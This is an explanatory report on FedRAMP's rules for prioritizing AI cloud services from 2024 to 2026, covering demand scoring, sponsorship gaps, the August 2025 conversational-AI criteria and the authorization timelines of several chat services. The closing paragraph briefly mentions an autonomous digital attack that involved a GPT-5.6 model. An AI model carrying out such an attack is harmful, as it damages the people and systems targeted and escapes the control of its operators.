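### From the JAB's worksheet to a new formula

The draft had no demand formula of its own. It asked applicants for the information in the demand worksheet of the JAB, the FedRAMP Board's predecessor. That worksheet was designed for a competition that providers with an agency sponsor could avoid, but those providers would still have had to fill it in. The draft itself set no minimum score.

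The JAB had once expected much more demand, at least for services it had already authorized. In an email, FedRAMP (2016) put the threshold for these at six agency customers, because it wanted the JAB's work monitoring each service after authorization to benefit as much of the government as possible. The threshold was open to change, so it may have been different by 2024, and it applied to authorized services rather than applicants. Still, a minimum of one agency customer was low by comparison. A lower minimum makes sense for new technology because few agencies will have had time to adopt it, and because the sponsoring agency does the monitoring on the agency route.

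GSA said in June that it had adjusted the formula to focus on providers with current demand, "not just future demand." FedRAMP's guidance likewise called current customers the most important factor. This made the score harder to inflate, but also made it harder for new companies to get priority.

### What this meant for newcomers

Indirect and potential customers together could add at most 4 points to an applicant's score. They could therefore never make up for a gap of five or more agency customers, and could at best turn a gap of four into a tie. For example, an applicant with one agency customer could score at most 5 points, so it always ranked below a competitor with six, which scored at least 6.

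Suppose a small company sells a chatbot that one agency has agreed to sponsor. Eight more agencies have asked for proposals, and four authorized cloud services use the chatbot. The company has reached the limits on points from proposal requests and from cloud services, and has 5 points in total. If three competitors each have six agencies, they take all the places for chat, and the small company stays in the ordinary queue. Since more requests for proposals would not raise its score, it would need another agency to become a customer or agree to sponsor it.

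These limits mattered only when a category had more applicants than places. Otherwise, the small company needed only 3 points to be eligible alongside much larger ones. The separate API category also helped, because under the final rules a company that sells access to a model no longer competed with finished chatbots for the same places. Such a company is also more likely to have indirect customers, since other cloud services can build on its model.

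Some of the strongest competitors may have been absent too. A provider adding AI to a service FedRAMP had already authorized had to use the change process instead, so it would not have taken a place. Customers of a company's other products didn't count, since FedRAMP asked which agencies used the AI service itself. But a large company that submitted a separate AI product could ask its existing government customers to become partners, and each one that agreed was worth a full point.

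Many newcomers found the requirement for one current customer harder to meet. An agency only had to be willing to work with the provider, but several providers had told GAO that such agencies were scarce. On July 22, 2024, during the first application window, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, complained that several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used and relied on other agencies' work. FedRAMP quoted this complaint in its 2025 review and acknowledged that new services had faced a shortage of sponsors and an expected two to three years to complete the process.

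The score therefore helped least where agencies had the most trouble getting a service. A company with six agency customers had already found agencies willing to use its product or help authorize it, while a company with a promising product but no sponsor couldn't apply for priority at all, even if a dozen agencies had asked it for proposals. Requiring a sponsor was practical because FedRAMP had few places to give and a service without one might never finish the process, but it meant that priority did little to help agencies find new services.

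## What happened after the final version came out?

FedRAMP had promised decisions on the first round by September 30, 2024, a month after applications closed. Searches on the framework found no list or count of the services it prioritized. The number could be from zero to twelve, or higher if GSA used its option to add places. The round is therefore no evidence of whether companies were interested in priority or whether priority helped them.

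The minutes of the July 16 meeting of FedRAMP's advisory committee (GSA, 2024) are one of the few records from the application period. FedRAMP staff gave an update on the framework, which was one of the main subjects of members' questions. The minutes don't list the questions or the number of applications. The only public commenter, the head of the company Terida, spoke about how difficult small cloud providers find the review process.

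FedRAMP later replaced the application windows with rolling applications. FedScoop's *Trump administration scraps AI-focused framework for FedRAMP*, published in early 2025, reports that the change was recent but gives no date or reason for it. Providers no longer had to wait for the next window, but early applicants may have gained the advantage that the draft would have given them.

### One route closes before its replacement opens

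The first round ran while OMB was reorganizing FedRAMP. In May 2024, the month before the final framework came out, the program office closed the JAB route, the only one that didn't need a sponsoring agency. It also paused the applications of providers already on that route.

OMB issued its plan for new routes to authorization, memo M-24-15, on July 25, in the middle of the application period. In it, Young told FedRAMP to support authorizations by one agency or by several acting together. She also created the "program authorization", which FedRAMP's director would sign. It was for services with no sponsor that a number of agencies could reasonably be expected to use, which would include a popular chatbot from a company new to government. Young also wanted agencies to be able to try a service for up to 12 months on a temporary authorization. To speed up reviews, she told FedRAMP to automate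 them where possible and to accept some of the security certifications companies already held.

None of this helped applicants right away. On August 12, FedRAMP announced that it would work toward program authorizations for a limited number of providers that the JAB had already chosen but that had no agency partner. A month later, it told at least one of these providers by email that agency sponsorship was the only way to get authorized until a pilot was ready.

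On September 26, four days before the first-round decisions were due, the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability (2024) quoted both messages in a letter to GSA's administrator, Robin Carnahan. Nancy Mace, the Republican subcommittee chair who signed the letter, wrote that the administration had "created a bottleneck" by closing a route before it had an alternative. The committee had asked about the transition in November 2023, and Carnahan had replied that FedRAMP aimed to honor its commitments to providers already in the process.

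Mace's letter criticized a Democratic administration and gives only one side of the dispute, but the two messages she quoted are hard to reconcile. She didn't mention the AI framework, though the closure affected it too. A service that won priority in 2024 could use it only on the agency route, so it still needed a sponsor. The JAB had earlier prioritized the stranded providers, and companies considering the new framework could see how little that priority had helped them when the program changed.

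### The end of the framework

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025. On January 28, FedRAMP removed the framework's web page, citing the revocation in its change log. FedScoop reported that the framework no longer existed, citing an unnamed person with direct knowledge. GSA didn't respond to FedScoop's request for comment before publication. The change log supports the source's account, although it records only the page's removal.

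Biden had ordered a framework that would last at least two years from its date of issue, so the final version should have run until at least June 2026. It lasted seven months, or a year counting from the draft. A service that FedRAMP chose on September 30, 2024, would have had priority for about four months.

FedRAMP kept its power to set priorities. The 2022 law was still in force, and the change log shows that FedRAMP was still carrying out Young's memo in August 2025. But for almost seven months it had no special rules for AI, so AI companies had to apply like any other cloud provider or work with one that was already authorized.

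### AI through clouds that FedRAMP had already authorized

Many AI companies took the second option, which let agencies use their models inside a cloud service that FedRAMP had already authorized. FedScoop reported that FedRAMP had cleared several authorized providers to offer AI tools this way, including tools built on Azure OpenAI, which runs OpenAI's models in Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with Palantir and Amazon Web Services. By August 2025, according to FedScoop, agencies could connect their own software to Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud.

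This arrangement did not depend on the framework, under which additions to authorized services went through the change process. It made AI companies depend on the cloud companies for their government sales and didn't necessarily give agencies the AI companies' own products. An agency could build a tool on OpenAI's models in Microsoft's cloud and still have no access to ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot that OpenAI sells to organizations. In early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were considering seeking their own authorizations, which would let them sell directly to agencies.

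### The August 2025 rules

The next set of AI priority rules began with a letter of August 12, 2025, in which the federal Chief Information Officers (CIO) Council urgently asked the FedRAMP Board to prioritize conversational AI for federal workers. The Board agreed in an electronic vote, and the rules took effect on August 18. As the 2024 framework had planned for later technologies, a council made the proposal and the Board decided on it. The process took six days, though the 2024 timetable allowed two and a half to four months. GSA presented the rules as support for Trump's AI Action Plan, which the White House had published in July.

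The rules relied on FedRAMP 20x, a new kind of review that GSA had announced in March 2025. A provider shows that it meets a set of measurable "Key Security Indicators" instead of mainly describing its security in writing, and software collects and checks much of the evidence, as OpenAI (2026) explains in its account of going through the process.

FedRAMP (2025) limited priority to services that give access to "conversational AI engines" designed for routine and repeated use by federal workers. A service had to meet all five of these criteria:

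- It has features that large organizations need: single sign-on, automatic management of user accounts, access rights based on a person's role, and real-time analytics.
- It guarantees that customers' data is separate and protected. Model information from training on a customer's data cannot leave that customer's environment without permission.
- At least five of the 24 major agencies want it, or the CIO Council has specifically recommended it.
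- Agencies can buy it through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a set of government-wide contracts.
- It can meet the requirements for a 20x authorization within two months of being accepted for priority.

The main differences from the 2024 rules are:

| | Final version, June 2024 | New rules, August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eligible services | Chat, code, image generation and general-purpose APIs | Conversational AI for federal workers |
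| Information about the model | Public model cards | No stated requirement |
| Demand | 3 points, including at least one current customer | Five major agencies or a CIO Council recommendation |
| Number of places | Twelve at first | No stated limit |
| Government data | No general AI training unless the agency opts in | Data kept separate; results of training stay with the customer unless it agrees otherwise |
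| Review | Normal process with an earlier start | 20x pilot, with requirements met within two months |

The new rules covered fewer kinds of AI. The maker of a stand-alone image generator could have applied in 2024 but not in 2025. The required features concerned how an agency's technology staff would manage the product, not the model's quality or size. FedRAMP did not repeat the phrase "primary purpose", so a chat assistant inside an office suite might have qualified, though the criteria are unclear on this.

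The 2025 demand test required five agencies, while the 2024 minimum was one current customer. Parts of one department also no longer counted separately, which made the threshold harder to reach. Yet some companies could meet it more easily because it did not require a sponsor. Suppose five departments wanted a chatbot but none would sponsor it. In 2024, they would have counted as potential customers, worth 1.25 points in total, and the company could not have applied. In 2025, the chatbot could meet the demand test.

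The alternative, a recommendation from the CIO Council, gave officials more discretion. GSA later called the criteria "objective", and most are fairly easy to check, but FedRAMP published no standard for the council's recommendations. By contrast, any company could work out its 2024 demand score in advance. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said in September that the council was drawing up a "top-tier list" of the services agencies most wanted, according to Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025).

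GSA's 2024 data rule restricted what a provider could use government data for, while FedRAMP's 2025 rule restricted where the results of training could go. Both seem to allow a provider to tune a model for one agency's own use, but they prevent it from putting what the model learned into a product for everyone unless the agency agrees.

FedRAMP no longer had a formal limit on places, but it had fewer staff. Its director, Pete Waterman, said in September 2025 that its $22 million budget had been cut in half that January and that its staff had gone from 80 to 28. Even so, GSA (2025) reported 114 authorizations in fiscal year 2025 by July, more than double both the previous year's total and the 50 FedRAMP had planned. When GSA announced the AI rules, it acknowledged that focusing on AI would affect the timelines of FedRAMP's other projects.

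The largest change was in what providers gained from being prioritized. In the 2024 draft, FedRAMP said that prioritization would not create new routes to authorization. In 2025, prioritized providers followed a separate process similar to the first 20x pilot. They contacted Waterman directly, got extra help before submitting, and could submit at any time. FedRAMP and the Board would also encourage agencies to adopt their services once authorized.

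### Which services got through, and how long they took

ChatGPT Enterprise became the first service on FedRAMP's list on September 2, 2025. It had a CIO Council recommendation and demand from more than five major agencies. The second was Perplexity, a search service that answers questions using several companies' language models. On November 19, GSA announced a contract that let agencies use Perplexity for 18 months for 25 cents each, and described it as one of only two AI services with priority so far. FedScoop's *Perplexity becomes second AI platform cleared for FedRAMP prioritization* (2025) called this priority status "prioritized authorization", but Perplexity's authorization was still more than two months away.

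Google's Gemini for Government was probably the third AI service to receive priority. On December 31, GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) reported that the first three, which it did not name, were on track for low-level authorizations in January 2026. Official listings give authorization dates in January and early February for ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. FedRAMP had promised to add services to its list as they qualified, so others may have received priority since.

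| Service | Priority | Low-level authorization | Time between them | Moderate-level authorization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | September 2, 2025 | Probably January 9, 2026 | About 18 weeks | Announced April 27, 2026 |
| Gemini for Government | No date found | January 21, 2026 | Nine weeks at most, if it had priority | None found |
| Perplexity Enterprise | Announced November 19, 2025 | February 1, 2026 | About 11 weeks | October 28, 2026 |

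The dates for the low level come from FedRAMP's listings for ChatGPT, *Gemini for Government* and *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform*. ChatGPT's date is the least certain because its listing now shows the moderate level next to the January date. The nine-week maximum for Gemini depends on GSA's count of two services on November 19 being complete.

Fast Company's *OpenAI, Google, and Perplexity near approval to host AI directly* (2026) conflicts with all three dates. It reported on February 19, citing an unnamed source, that the companies were still "on the verge" of low-level approval. The official dates are probably more reliable, though FedRAMP may have published the listings after the dates shown on them.

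Going by those dates, neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity received its authorization within two months of getting priority. The two-month criterion covered the provider's ability to meet the requirements, so it didn't commit FedRAMP to a decision by then. But OpenAI had planned to finish by early November 2025. A government shutdown from October 1 to November 12 may explain some of the delay, although ChatGPT would have taken about 12 weeks even without those six weeks.

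All these times are much shorter than the two to three years that FedRAMP had said a new service could expect under the old system. Most of the gain in speed probably came from 20x, the different review that these services also went through, rather than from priority. FedRAMP published the process for the first 20x pilot on May 30, 2025, and authorized four services in July, before the AI priority rules existed.

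Authorization at the moderate level, which is for more sensitive data, took longer. OpenAI announced its moderate authorization, which also covers its API, nearly eight months after ChatGPT got priority. Perplexity took about 11 months, going by the October 28 date in EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026). By then, FedRAMP had renamed authorizations "certifications" and replaced the levels with classes. Class C roughly matches the old moderate level.

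Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that Perplexity received the first Class C certification under the complete 20x rules, which FedRAMP published in June 2026. ChatGPT and Gemini still had pilot certifications in early November. Nearly 100 other products had begun the 20x process, including one from Anthropic.

It is less clear how many agencies use these services. The public listings show one authorization letter for ChatGPT, two for Gemini and three for Perplexity, which would be very little reuse for products chosen for their high demand. But FedRAMP said in November that agencies were already widely using products from the 20x pilot, and that it lacked the data to show this in its listings.

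OpenAI has also changed the models behind its authorized service. It offered agencies GPT-5.5 in April 2026. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the GPT-5.6 models followed in August through ChatGPT Enterprise. The August release came weeks after an autonomous digital attack that involved one of the GPT-5.6 models. The 2025 priority criteria covered data protection, account management, demand and purchasing, but included no test of how a model behaves.
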